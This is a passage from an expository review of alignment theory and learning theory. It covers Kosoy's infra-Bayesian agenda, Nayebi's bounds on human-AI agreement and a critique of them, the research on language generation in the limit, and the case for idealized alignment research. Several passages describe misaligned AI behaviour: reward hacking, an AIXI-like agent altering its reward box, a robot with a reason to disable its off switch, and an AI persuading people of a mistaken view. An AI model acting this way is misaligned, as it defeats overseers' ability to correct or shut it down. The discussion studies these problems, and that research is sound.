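Kosoy's 2023 overview proposed research on extending the bandit results to reinforcement learning and on finding a more general measure of a problem's difficulty. The COLT paper made progress on both within two years. The overview also proposed studying the computational complexity of learning in imprecise bandits, which neither of the 2025 papers addresses.

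The JMLR and COLT bounds also cover only part of infra-Bayesianism, the case of plain credal sets. In the full theory, each distribution in a set comes with a scale factor and a constant. The constant records the value of possibilities that later observations have ruled out, which keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan.

Other parts of the agenda are less developed. Kosoy wants a prior that favors simple hypotheses and is rich enough to describe the real world, but allows an agent to plan and learn in polynomial time. The known priors with efficient algorithms fail at least one of these requirements. One candidate is a language for describing large environments as combinations of smaller ones, so that an agent can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. Kosoy lists regret bounds for it as future work.

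Traps remain a problem because credal sets don't make mistakes reversible. When traps are possible, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard for a handful of simple, deterministic hypotheses, so there is almost certainly no efficient algorithm for the general case. Kosoy suggests studying approximations, or agents that start with a few actions known to be safe and use them to discover more.

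Kosoy also proposes agents that run programs to learn about the results of computations, much as they learn about the world by acting in it. Such an agent would need a theory of logical uncertainty, and she explains why logical induction isn't enough. Her objections include that its guarantees are purely asymptotic, without useful rates, and that it doesn't address computational complexity. Learning theorists supposedly have the same two complaints about alignment theory, and Kosoy is one of its leading practitioners.

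## Alignment lower bounds that hold even with unlimited computing power

A lower bound on the number of messages agents need is stronger if it holds even for agents with unlimited computing power, because it then applies to real agents too. An agent with unlimited computing power can follow every procedure that a real computer can, and many more. If none of these procedures solves a problem with fewer than a million messages, no practical one does either. An upper bound proved for such agents may not apply to real ones, because they may lack the computing power to achieve it.

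Several negative results from earlier sections hold however much computing power the learner has, including Gold's on learning from text and Plaut's on agents that ask too few questions. More time also doesn't help a learner that fails even in the limit, because it never reaches a point after which it is reliably right.

If learning theorists avoid alignment theory because of intractability, that objection should not apply to lower bounds that hold even with unlimited computing power. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has tried to prove such bounds for alignment in general. In a 2025 talk at a conference of the UK's AI Security Institute, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, Nayebi offered the operating principle that if something is already inefficient for ideal agents, we should avoid it in practice.

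### Alignment as agreement

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) treats alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives. Each objective j is a function f_j that assigns every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. For example, the states could be a chatbot's possible replies in different contexts, and the objectives could be helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each agent has its own prior over the states and some private information, so agents may expect different scores for the same objective.

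The agents send messages and update by Bayes' rule. They reach ⟨M, N, ε, δ⟩-agreement when, for every objective and every pair of agents i and k,

Pr(|E_i[f_j] − E_k[f_j]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

where E_i[f_j] is the score agent i expects, given everything it has learned. If a person expects a reply to score 0.3 for harm and an AI expects 0.8, they disagree at ε = 0.1. When the AI reports its 0.8, the person can infer something about what the AI knows and revise the 0.3.

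This model builds on Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that if two Bayesians start with the same prior and their opinions are common knowledge, those opinions must be equal. In 2005 Scott Aaronson showed that two such agents can get within ε of each other, with high probability, after a number of messages that doesn't depend on how much they know. Nayebi dropped the assumption of a common prior and allowed many agents and objectives.

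Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard for rational agents with unlimited computing power and perfect communication, practical settings "can only be harder". This holds for computing power but not for rationality, which by definition requires each agent to use all its information. Two agents that ignore what they know and always answer 0.5 agree immediately. Their agreement is worthless, but it shows that less rational agents can sometimes agree more easily. In a revised version published under the same title at AAAI, a large AI conference, Nayebi (2026) dropped "only" from one such claim but kept it in another.

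### The general lower bound

Nayebi's main result is that, for some objectives and priors, the agents must exchange on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits, whatever protocol they use. The proof gives each agent a random whole number that only it knows. The objective is the sum of these numbers, scaled so that each contributes between 0 and 1/2.

The bound comes from looking at two of the agents and treating the other numbers as known. If one agent sends the other t bits about its number, the message can distinguish at most 2^t groups of possible values. The chance that their expectations are then within ε of each other is at most about 2ε · 2^t. This chance has to be at least 1 − δ, so t must be at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)). With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 5.57, so the agent has to send at least six bits. The argument doesn't limit how much either agent can compute, so the bound holds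 even with unlimited computing power.

Nayebi then multiplies this amount by the number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2, and by the number of objectives. Multiplying by the number of objectives is reasonable because each objective's numbers are independent, but multiplying by the number of pairs is a mistake because one message can help many pairs at once.

Suppose there are N = 1,000 agents and one objective. Each agent rounds its contribution to the nearest ε/N and sends it to one agent, the hub, using 16 bits. The hub adds the contributions and sends the total to every other agent, using 26 bits for each. The rounding errors sum to at most ε/2, so any two agents' expectations differ by at most ε. The exchange takes about 42,000 bits, but multiplying the lower bound for one pair by the number of pairs would imply that at least 2.8 million are necessary.

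The example also breaks the model's rule that scores lie between 0 and 1, since the sum of 1,000 contributions can reach 500. Nayebi notes that any objective can be rescaled to fit, but rescaling this one also shrinks the disagreements. The objective becomes an average of 1,000 numbers, and no single number can move it by more than 0.001, so with ε = 0.01 the agents agree before anyone sends a message.

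A simpler example gives a weaker bound that does hold. Suppose the score is a random number between 0 and 1 that one agent knows and the others know nothing about. If messages go to one agent at a time, each of the other N − 1 agents must receive at least 5.57 bits. The total number of bits therefore grows at least in proportion to M × N. The problem used in the proof doesn't require growth in proportion to N², though some other problem might.

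| Agents | Objectives | Bits, multiplying by pairs | Bits, one agent informs the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 560 | 220 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 billion |

The larger figure in the last row is only about 350 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. One person and one AI would need about 700 kilobytes to agree on a million objectives, roughly the plain text of a long novel. If the person took ten seconds to rate each objective, rating them all would take about 350 eight-hour days. This is tedious but possible, and learning theorists would consider growth in proportion to M efficient.

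The number of bits required becomes impossibly large only if M is itself exponential. For instance, a world with 100 yes-or-no features has about 10^30 states, and a separate objective for each state would require more bits than anyone could send. Nayebi has such cases in mind when concluding that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable". But whether human values are like this is an empirical question. In the proof, knowing the answer for one objective reveals nothing about the others, but someone who knows what a person thinks about lying can guess a lot about what they think about fraud.

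### Different starting beliefs

The general bound uses a common prior, so it doesn't measure the effect of starting with different beliefs. Nayebi gives two further bounds that do, using the prior distance ν, which measures how much the agents' priors would have to change to become identical. The first covers protocols that leave the agents' beliefs sufficiently closer together than they began, and replaces log(1/ε) with ν + log(1/ε). Since ν is at most 1 in this theorem, the bound barely changes.

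The other bound is more interesting, because it depends on D, the number of states. It covers protocols in which the agents first establish a common prior and each bit changes the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a factor of β. The bound is on the order of

M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε))

with the N² again coming from adding up pairs.

In the proof, the states form a chain. One agent thinks each state is slightly more likely than the one before it, and another thinks it is less likely by the same factor. These small differences compound, so the agents disagree enormously about how likely the first state is relative to the last. Measured in logarithms, this gap shrinks by at most a fixed amount with each bit. With ν = 0.1 and β = 3, two agents need at least 91 bits for 1,000 states and about 98 million for 2^30 states, the number that 30 yes-or-no features produce. The number of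 bits needed is exponential in the number of features, even for agents with unlimited computing power, but only if they resolve their differences in this particular way.

### Upper bounds and bounded agents

Nayebi also proves that agreement is always possible, with an algorithm that takes at most on the order of

M · N² · D + M³ · N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

messages. For each objective, the agents take turns announcing the scores they expect. As long as they disagree, someone soon hears an announcement that rules out some states. After on the order of N²D messages, their remaining beliefs are compatible with a common prior. They adopt it and continue with Aaronson's method. The bound still holds if the agents say only "high", "medium" or "low", which takes two bits.

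The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate with D for protocols that build a common prior, but the upper bound's second term can be far larger than anything in the lower bounds. Nayebi nevertheless describes the bounds as closely matching. For two agents, one objective, 1,000 states, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound's first term is 4,000 and its second is 512 million, ignoring constants, while the general lower bound is six bits. With 1,000 agents and a million objectives, the second term is about 10^45. Nayebi presents the algorithm as proof that agreement is achievable, not as a method to use.

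These bounds count messages and ignore computation. To account for computation, Nayebi considers agents that can evaluate an objective in any given state and sample from one another's priors, but can't sample directly from beliefs updated on the conversation. Before they start talking, the agents build a tree of samples with one level for each message and B branches from each sample, so a conversation of R messages requires about B^R samples. At ε = 1/2, B has to be at least 80 to 100. With B = 100, a conversation of 40 messages takes 10^80 samples, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe.

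The requirement is much higher if an observer must be unable to tell the agents from perfect Bayesians. For two agents with a common prior and one objective, Nayebi calculates that the number of operations has about 19 trillion digits, even with very loose tolerances. But this is an upper bound for one algorithm, so it doesn't show that agreement is this hard for real agents.

Agents can reach agreement much more easily if they don't have to imitate perfect Bayesians. In 2025, Natalie Collina and colleagues published efficient agreement protocols that need no common prior. They require only that each party's predictions be calibrated in certain ways. For example, events that a party gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time.

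Nayebi gives a lower bound for agents that rely on sample trees. If two agents' priors differ by a small distance ν, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples before their first message. A hazard with a probability of one in a billion would take about a billion samples to find. In Nayebi's worst case, ν shrinks exponentially with the number of states D, as e^(−D), so with only 50 states the agents would need about 5 × 10^21 samples.

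### What follows for practice

The most secure conclusion is that no AI, however intelligent, can work out what only a person knows. If people care about many unrelated things, someone has to supply the information about each. Nayebi therefore recommends aligning an AI to a small set of objectives people can agree on, and suggests corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. This advice relies on the amount of information needed growing with the number of objectives, M, so the mistake about pairs doesn't affect it.

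How much the advice matters depends on where the information comes from. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader argued that a language model's training data, roughly 10^15 bits, may already contain most of what it needs to know about human values. Nayebi replied that the bound applies wherever the bits are obtained. This is true, but the bound doesn't measure how hard the bits are to obtain, and existing text is much easier to obtain than new answers from people.

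The sampling result also supports the advice to concentrate testing on dangerous situations, because random tests will rarely find them. Nayebi further concludes that reward hacking, in which an AI gets high scores in ways its designers didn't intend, is "globally inevitable", but the theorem doesn't establish this. The agents in the model discuss scores but never act to increase them, so the model leaves out the optimization that leads an AI to exploit a rare flaw. The model also assumes that agents find hazards only by sampling, when they could inspect the system or ask an expert. And a hazard with a probability of one in a billion changes an expected score by at most one part in a billion, so agents could agree to within ε without noticing it. Nayebi notes that the framework can also model rare events by choosing objectives that give them more weight.

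The broader claims depend on treating alignment as agreement, which is in some ways too weak a standard. An AI that persuades everyone to share its mistaken view meets that standard, and Nayebi acknowledges that the framework doesn't define what is safe.

Agreement can also be more than alignment requires. A translator doesn't have to share a client's politics, and an AI can serve each of a thousand users well even if they disagree with one another. Plaut's agent needs its mentor's advice only for situations like those it meets, not the mentor's score for every state. Nayebi partly answers this objection by pointing out that an objective can record just whether an action is the best one, so agents can agree on what to do without agreeing on exact scores. They would still have to agree on what to do for every objective on the list.

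### Reception

AAAI accepted the paper for a special track on AI alignment, where Nayebi gave a talk in January 2026. The track's reviewers were presumably already interested in alignment, so the acceptance is weak evidence about learning theorists' interest. In November 2025, Nayebi posted the paper on the report server for complexity researchers where Garrabrant and colleagues had posted logical induction. In June 2026, Nayebi presented it at an event marking fifty years of Aumann's theorem, which suggests some interest among people who study agreement for its own sake. In the acknowledgments, Nayebi thanks Aaronson for discussions and Nina Balcan, a prominent learning theorist, for comments on a draft.

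None of this counts as theorists building on the result, though the paper is recent. Theorists had already shown interest in the underlying question. Aaronson's paper and the one by Collina and colleagues both appeared at the Symposium on Theory of Computing, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Aaronson asked how many messages agents needed and whether they could do the necessary computations efficiently, and Collina and colleagues made efficiency their main goal.

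## Language generation in the limit, an asymptotic theory that theorists took up

In 2016, a reviewer criticized one of MIRI's papers by comparing it to Gold's work on learning in the limit, which most learning theorists had long since abandoned. Gold's model became popular again in 2024, when Kleinberg and Mullainathan used it in *Language Generation in the Limit* to study how a learner could generate text. They proved a theorem that holds only in the limit and allows the learner unlimited computing time. The theorem has no connection to alignment, and theorists have written dozens of papers that build on it. This suggests that asymptotic guarantees alone do not put learning theorists off.

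### Generating a language without identifying it

The model is a game played with a finite or infinite list of languages, each containing infinitely many strings. An adversary secretly picks one language as the target and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string appears eventually. After each one, the learner outputs a string. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it outputs is in the target and has not yet been shown by the adversary. The learner can check whether any string belongs to any language on the list, but nobody tells it which language is the target or whether its outputs were right.

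Suppose the list has three languages, each nested inside the one before: the positive whole numbers, the even numbers and the multiples of 4. The target is the even numbers. The learner picks the smallest language that fits everything it has seen and outputs the lowest number in it that the adversary hasn't shown.

| Number shown | Languages that still fit | Learner's output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | All three | 8 |
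| 12 | All three | 8 |
| 6 | Whole numbers, even numbers | 2 |
| 2 | Whole numbers, even numbers | 8 |

Every output is correct, even while the learner is using the wrong language, because multiples of 4 are also even. The learner can never be certain that the target is the even numbers, since an odd number could still appear. The more obvious strategy of keeping the first language on the list until the evidence rules it out could produce odd numbers forever, because no even number contradicts the hypothesis "all whole numbers".

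With only three languages, a learner could also identify the target in Gold's sense, by always guessing the smallest language that fits. For some infinite lists, identification is impossible, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan show with arithmetic progressions. In a simpler version of their example, the list contains the set of all integers and, for every integer a, the set of integers from a upward. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "0 upward". It then shows −1 and continues upward until the learner guesses "−1 upward", then shows −2, and so on. If the learner never makes the expected guess at some stage, the adversary keeps counting upward and the learner fails on that language. If the learner always makes it, the adversary eventually shows every integer, and the learner has wrongly guessed a smaller set infinitely often. Generating from this list is still easy,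 because the learner can output a number one higher than any it has seen, which belongs to every language that fits.

Gold had shown that no learner can identify every regular language from examples alone. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists of languages allow identification, and few interesting ones do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable list, meaning any list whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

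On an infinite list, there may be no smallest language that fits, so at step t the learner considers only the first t languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a language critical if it fits all the strings so far and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also fits. The learner outputs an unseen string from the last critical language. Suppose the target is number 50 on the list. Each of the 49 languages before it either contains the whole target or lacks one of the target's strings. The adversary must eventually show the missing string, which rules that language out. After some finite time, the target therefore becomes critical and stays critical. From then on, the last critical language is either the target or a later language that lies inside it, so the learner's outputs are correct.

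Kleinberg and Mullainathan first proved their result for a learner that can determine whether one infinite language lies inside another, which no program can do in general. They then replaced this step with comparisons of longer and longer finite portions of the languages. The resulting algorithm is computable as long as a program can check which strings belong to which languages, so it is much less idealized than AIXI. But the guarantee is as weak as Gold's, because the adversary can hold back a crucial string for an arbitrarily long time.

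### The response

Kleinberg and Mullainathan presented their paper as a spotlight at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2024. *GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a library of computer-checkable proofs that covers 30 papers on the subject, and it numbers the papers in the literature up to at least 39. Follow-ups have appeared at COLT and Algorithmic Learning Theory, and at STOC, FOCS and SODA, three leading conferences in theoretical computer science. They study variations such as noisy examples, feedback, privacy and, in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026), learners with limited memory.

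Much of this work replaces "eventually" with a more definite guarantee. Kleinberg and Mullainathan began by proving that, for any finite list, some fixed number of examples is always enough. Li, Raman and Tewari then defined three levels of guarantee. At the lowest level, the number of examples the learner needs can depend on both the target and the order in which the adversary reveals it. At the middle level it can depend only on the target, and at the highest it is the same for every target on the list. They showed that a list allows the highest level exactly when its "closure dimension" is finite, meaning the size of the largest finite set of strings that some group of languages on the list has in common. If two languages share exactly a million strings, the adversary can show all of those first and leave the learner to guess which language to use, so the learner needs a million and one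 examples to be sure of being right.

*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024; published at COLT 2025) proves that every countable list allows the middle level. It also proves that a learner can't achieve this level if it can only check whether particular strings belong to particular languages, even when the list has only two languages. The stronger guarantee therefore requires more computing power than the original one.

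Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a learner can avoid errors and also have breadth, meaning that it can produce everything in the target. Their algorithm may end up producing only smaller and smaller parts of the target. Within about seven months, Charikar and Pabbaraju found that these two goals unavoidably conflict, and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas independently found the same in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), which appeared at STOC in 2025.

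Kalavasis and colleagues based their argument on Gold's work. Suppose a learner could produce every unseen string in the target and nothing else. One could then test whether an unseen string belongs to the target by checking whether the learner could produce it. This is the kind of information Gold's informant provides, and it would be enough to identify the target. So when a learner can't identify the languages on a list from examples alone, it can't generate from them with breadth and without errors either. The argument requires a way to determine whether a learner could produce a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that such a method exists for any generator that writes one token at a time, as language models do.

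If examples are drawn at random from a fixed distribution and the learner doesn't need breadth, its probability of error after n examples is at most C·e^(−cn), where C and c depend on the distribution. If c is one in a billion, this bound falls by only about 10% over the first hundred million examples. The learner has no access to the distribution, so it can't use this result to calculate how well it will do after a given number of examples.

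In *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) found an explicit bound by counting the learner's mistakes, regardless of when they happen. If two languages share a million strings, the learner's last mistake may come at step 1,000,001, but that may be its only mistake.

Their algorithm for finite lists resembles exponential weighting. Each language starts with a weight of 1. A string's score is the total weight of the languages that contain it, and the learner outputs the unseen string with the highest score. When the adversary reveals its next string, the learner discards the languages that lack it and doubles the weight of each remaining language that lacks the learner's own output. The total weight never rises, because the learner's string scored at least as high as the adversary's. But every mistake doubles the weight of the true language. With a million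 languages, the total starts at a million, so the true language's weight can double at most 19 times, and the learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

For an infinite list of languages, Kleinberg and colleagues show that the number of mistakes on the ith language need grow only as log i. But a learner that matches Charikar and Pabbaraju's guarantee about when it makes its last mistake must make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to i.

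### Limits on data and computation

Theorists took longer to ask what resources generation requires. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, which shares its main title with the original paper, studied how many examples a learner needs for standard families of languages. For context-free languages, which include the syntax of many programming languages, no algorithm can take two grammars and calculate a sufficient number of examples. The proof turns any program into a pair of grammars. If the program halts after t steps, the two languages have exactly 2^t strings in common. A sufficient number of examples would therefore give a limit on how long the program could run before halting. Running the program for that long would show whether it ever halts, which no algorithm can determine in general.

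For regular languages, the number of examples needed is computable but enormous. For four languages made of strings of 0s and 1s, each recognizable by a machine with ten states, the general upper bound is 2^10,000, a number with 3,011 digits. Some families need a number of examples that grows doubly exponentially with the number of languages. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, and *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit with Noise* (2026) extends the question to learners that also deal with prompts and feedback.

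Jimenez, Kozachinskiy and Opazo (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, asked which families allow an efficient learner that makes only a polynomial number of mistakes. One example is rules such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 8 is off, or switch 12 is on". With 100 switches there are about 1.3 million such rules, so a learner with unlimited computing power makes at most about 20 mistakes. They proved that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can keep to a polynomial number of mistakes as the number of switches grows. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on the assumption that they exist.

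The proof shows that an efficient learner could forge digital signatures. If it could handle each rule separately, it could also handle many at once, because each rule would add only a limited number of mistakes. A long enough set of such rules can describe what makes a signature valid, so after seeing a moderate number of valid signatures, the learner would have to produce a new one. Yet the same family of rules can be learned efficiently in Valiant's PAC model, so generation, though easier than identification in Gold's model, can be harder than PAC learning once computing time counts.

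*On Computational Hardness of Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) proves a more extreme gap in a setting where every learner can consult the same random function. For one specially constructed family, a learner with unlimited computing power makes no mistakes, while any efficient learner makes exponentially many mistakes in the worst case.

In July 2026, more than two years after the original paper, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) observed that the literature had largely ignored how much computation a generator uses, and suggested developing a complexity theory of language generation. Some theorists defend this idealization. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) argues that impossibility results in this model apply to any architecture, and that positive results describe "what is achievable in principle". Nayebi makes much the same argument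 for lower bounds on alignment.

The order of events counts against the usual explanation. Theorists took up the problem when it had only an asymptotic guarantee for infinite lists, and most of them didn't ask about efficiency for a long time. They did begin looking for rates and explicit bounds within months, so they evidently still preferred such results when they could get them.

### Universal consistency and universal rates

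Learning theorists also work without the kind of bound that Valiant's model requires when they study universal consistency. A universally consistent learner's error approaches the lowest possible level, whatever the relationship between inputs and labels. The classical theorems assume that the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Steve Hanneke has studied which other processes allow universal consistency, and whether a single learner can succeed on every process where some learner can. The conditions are so general that convergence can be arbitrarily slow, so theorists can't prove a general rate.

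Hanneke also worked with Olivier Bousquet and three other theorists on universal rates, a framework published at STOC in 2021 that Kalavasis and colleagues later adapted. Bousquet and colleagues fixed a distribution and studied how quickly the error falls as the number of examples, n, grows, with constants that can depend on the distribution. A PAC bound, by contrast, has to hold for all distributions at once. For yes-or-no classification, they found only three possibilities: the best achievable error falls exponentially, falls in proportion to 1/n, or can fall arbitrarily slowly.

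### What attracted theorists to the problem

The best-supported explanation is that the result surprised people who already knew the subject. Charikar and Pabbaraju call it "remarkable", and Kalavasis and colleagues find it surprising because it contrasts with strong negative results on identification. Gold's theorem is a classic, so many theorists could see at once why the new one was unexpected. Some results on AIXI are just as striking, such as Leike and Hutter's proof that every policy is Pareto optimal, which left an earlier theorem with little meaning. But that proof would surprise only people who knew the earlier theorem, and there were probably far fewer of them.

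There is also good evidence that language models helped draw theorists to this problem. Nearly all these papers mention them, and Jimenez and colleagues describe generation in the limit as one example of theorists adapting old models in response to the success of language models. Introductions are written partly to promote a paper, but the timing also suggests that language models played a role. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof uses little more than the idea of one set containing another, so Angluin could probably have proved the theorem in 1980, but nobody seems to have asked the question until machines were generating text.

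The connection to real systems is loose, though. The original model includes no probabilities and no neural network, and a theorem that covers every countable list of languages can't explain why language models learn human languages so well. But the model offers simple counterparts to some familiar problems. Outputs that don't belong to the target language resemble hallucinations, and a lack of breadth resembles mode collapse, in which a model produces only a narrow range of outputs. *Language Generation with Replay* (2026) adds a counterpart to model collapse, the deterioration of models that train on their own outputs. MIRI's reviewers, by contrast, couldn't see why anyone should care about the conditions in *Inductive Coherence*.

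Familiar tools made the follow-up work easier. *Language Generation with Replay* compares the closure dimension's role to that of the VC dimension in PAC learning, and Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm updates weights in a way that specialists in online learning would recognize. But Appel and Kosoy also built on a mainstream tool, and Plaut and colleagues used standard online learning throughout. Neither group's work has drawn a response on this scale, although their papers are newer. So familiar tools alone don't seem to be enough to attract this much follow-up work.

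The evidence about short definitions is similar. Charikar and Pabbaraju call the original algorithm "simple and elegant", and Li and Zhang formalized the basic version of the theorem in only about 330 lines of code, plus some shared definitions. It is therefore well established that the result is simple, but it is a conjecture that this attracted people. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent and the logical inductor also have short definitions, and no comparable literature has grown up around either.

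Theorists may also have taken up the problem because they could improve on the original guarantee. A small change to the model, such as counting mistakes instead of waiting for the last one, produced a new problem that they could solve. With AIXI, by contrast, the password game rules out the most natural kind of regret bound, and a newcomer can't get a better rate without changing the class of environments. This explanation fits how the field developed, but nobody has tested it.

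The authors' reputations are the most speculative explanation. Kleinberg is a prominent computer scientist, so a paper of his was likely to find readers. He also co-wrote several of the follow-ups, much as Hutter and his students wrote many of the papers on AIXI. But most of the other contributors have no obvious tie to him, and none of them cites his standing as a reason for working on the problem, though people rarely cite such reasons. Early work on uncomputable agents doesn't seem to have hurt Tor Lattimore's standing in the field, since he and Hanneke edited the proceedings of COLT in 2026.

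## The defence that idealized results state the right problem

Theorists took up language generation even though the first result was only a guarantee in the limit, perhaps because the problem was clear and they could improve on that result. Defenders of idealized alignment theory hope for something similar. They mostly concede that nobody will ever run AIXI, but argue that idealized results state the right problem, which others can then solve efficiently. This defence combines several claims, some better supported than others.

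### Chess on an unlimited computer

*Unbounded analysis*, an online article about the methods of alignment theory, uses computer chess as its main example. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside. He was right about the hidden person, but he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while chess moves do not. In 1950, Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly.

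Shannon's program lists every way a chess game could continue until it ends. The list is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program then works backward from the final positions, assuming each player always picks the best move. Shannon estimated there are about 10^120 possible games, so no computer could finish the search.

Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later. It still searched a tree of moves, but only to a limited depth, where it estimated how good each position was, as Shannon had also suggested. Programmers had meanwhile discovered alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the decision. If one move guarantees a draw and the opponent has a winning reply to another, the program can skip the other replies to that second move. With 30 legal moves in each position, a full search six moves deep ends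 in 729 million positions. In the best case, alpha-beta pruning reduces this to about 54,000 and still finds an equally good move.

Defenders conclude that people who couldn't program a task even on a computer with unlimited power don't yet understand it. It is certain, at least, that a task that is impossible with unlimited computing power is impossible in practice, because any program that works on a real computer would also work on an unlimited one.

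*MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 post by Nate Soares, used this idea to choose research problems. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible, even given a computer the size of Jupiter. An agent like AIXI treats each hypothesis about the world as a sealed program that outputs observations and rewards. It could learn to get high scores from an indestructible box that hands out scores. If the agent could open the box, its best plan would probably be to alter the box so that it always gives the highest score. To make diamond instead, the agent would have to look inside its hypotheses, find the carbon atoms, and keep track of them after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. A faster computer wouldn't help with any of this, so the exercise identifies a gap in understanding.

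But a working program doesn't prove understanding, since engineers can evidently solve a task in practice without first having a theoretical solution. Vanessa Kosoy told the interviewer Will Petillo that nobody has a good mathematical theory of why deep learning works, and that people found most of its details by trial and error.

Soares answers that trial and error is too risky for machines smarter than people. He cites a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. One solution used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board without radio waves would not have revealed the problem. The example is a good reason to understand a powerful search before running it, but it doesn't show that the best way to start is to assume unlimited computing power.

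Unlimited computing power can remove the difficulty that a theorist wants to study. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to replace itself with a modified version. The decision is easy if the agent can simulate the new version exactly, but then the new version has to be smaller than the old one. The interesting case is an agent that creates a successor at least as capable as itself. *Unbounded analysis* recommends turning such a complaint into a new requirement, here that the agent must judge its successor without predicting every action. It also treats a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign. One reviewer similarly complained that MIRI's work on logical uncertainty studied a problem caused by limited computing power while assuming that there was no limit.

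### Posing problems that others can see are open

Before the 2016 reviews came in, MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, explained what he thought the research was for in an email that Soares later published in part. In Yudkowsky's account, people first joke that holding an AI's off switch might be dangerous. Then someone recognizes an unsolved problem, someone solves it for unlimited computing power, and much later someone finds a version that works in practice. He thought most of the benefit came from "posing understandable problems crisply enough so that people can see they are open".

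Yudkowsky's example was utility indifference, Stuart Armstrong's proposal for an AI that doesn't care whether anyone switches it off. Suppose a robot expects a value of 100 if it keeps working and 0 if someone switches it off. It then has a reason to disable the switch. In a simple version of the proposal, the designers add 100 to the value of being switched off, so the robot gains nothing by resisting, but it also gains nothing by keeping the switch working. Yudkowsky wrote that Armstrong's original proposal had completely failed, but he still counted it as progress because anyone who knew about it would know which problem they had to solve.

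Reviews of proofs are a poor test of whether idealized results state the right problem. Yudkowsky expected the most useful ideas to be so simple that reviewers would think they could have come up with them. He would therefore expect unimpressed reviews even of a useful idea, and a bad idea would get them too.

A better test is whether other researchers take up the problems, and MIRI's record on this is mixed. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, reviewed the evidence in 2017. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI were publishing papers on corrigibility and on how to specify values, both topics that MIRI had proposed. Stuart Russell had made aligning AI with human values central to his work. MIRI's research on the foundations of reasoning had far fewer advocates. This fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on crisp problems. The off-switch problem is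 easy to explain to someone who has never heard of AIXI, but the reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* couldn't see why its conditions mattered.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, works on a problem that it can divide among academics from different fields. The task is to estimate a neural network's average output over random inputs, given the network's weights, with less computation than running the network on a large sample. ARC has an algorithm for a simple kind of network, the multilayer perceptron, and suggests asking academics to extend it to the kinds of functions they know best. The problem is crisp in Yudkowsky's sense, but its definition includes efficiency.

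### Heuristics and the ideals they approximate

One of Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that obstacles arising from Gödel's theorems would affect real AI systems, which would rely mostly on heuristics instead of proofs. Soares replied that if the heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, they probably won't work well either.

This is true of some obstacles. Suppose a program has to announce what a person will do next, and the person reads the announcement and does the opposite. Every program fails at this, however fast or sophisticated. Likewise, in the "Heaven or Hell" example, no learner can tell the two environments apart before its first choice.

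Other obstacles disappear when the approximation is crude enough. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior keeps pressing the left button because it is almost certain that pressing right would end all reward. If an agent with the same beliefs pressed right by accident 1% of the time, it would have a 63% chance of discovering its mistake within 100 steps. Its errors would work as exploration, though they could also be fatal in a world with real traps.

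Soares's claim is therefore reasonable for a particular obstacle once someone knows its cause, but not as a general rule. In the case that prompted it, he had already agreed with another adviser that principled probabilistic reasoners would probably avoid the trouble with Gödel's theorems. He noted that people manage to trust their own reasoning most of the time. He saw MIRI's task as turning that intuition into mathematics, and thought logical induction had partly done so.

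### Desiderata before algorithms

In a 2021 explanation of Kosoy's work, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes distinguished two ways of doing research. Many people start with a type of algorithm, such as a deep neural network, and look for ways to make it safe. Kosoy starts with desiderata, properties a safe AI should have, and looks for an algorithm that provably has them.

One of these desiderata is that an AI helping a person with a task should not make failure more likely than if the person worked alone. In Kosoy's proposed solution, the AI watches the person and learns to predict what they would do next and how they would later judge the results. Suppose the person's own behavior has at most a 1% chance of causing a disaster in the next hour. The AI samples five plans the person might have followed and picks the one it expects to turn out best. If it predicts the person accurately,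 the chance that at least one of the five is disastrous is at most 5%, so its choice can't be riskier than that, however badly it judges the plans. This limit would not hold if the AI considered every possible plan. The AI takes over only when the expected benefit outweighs the added risk.

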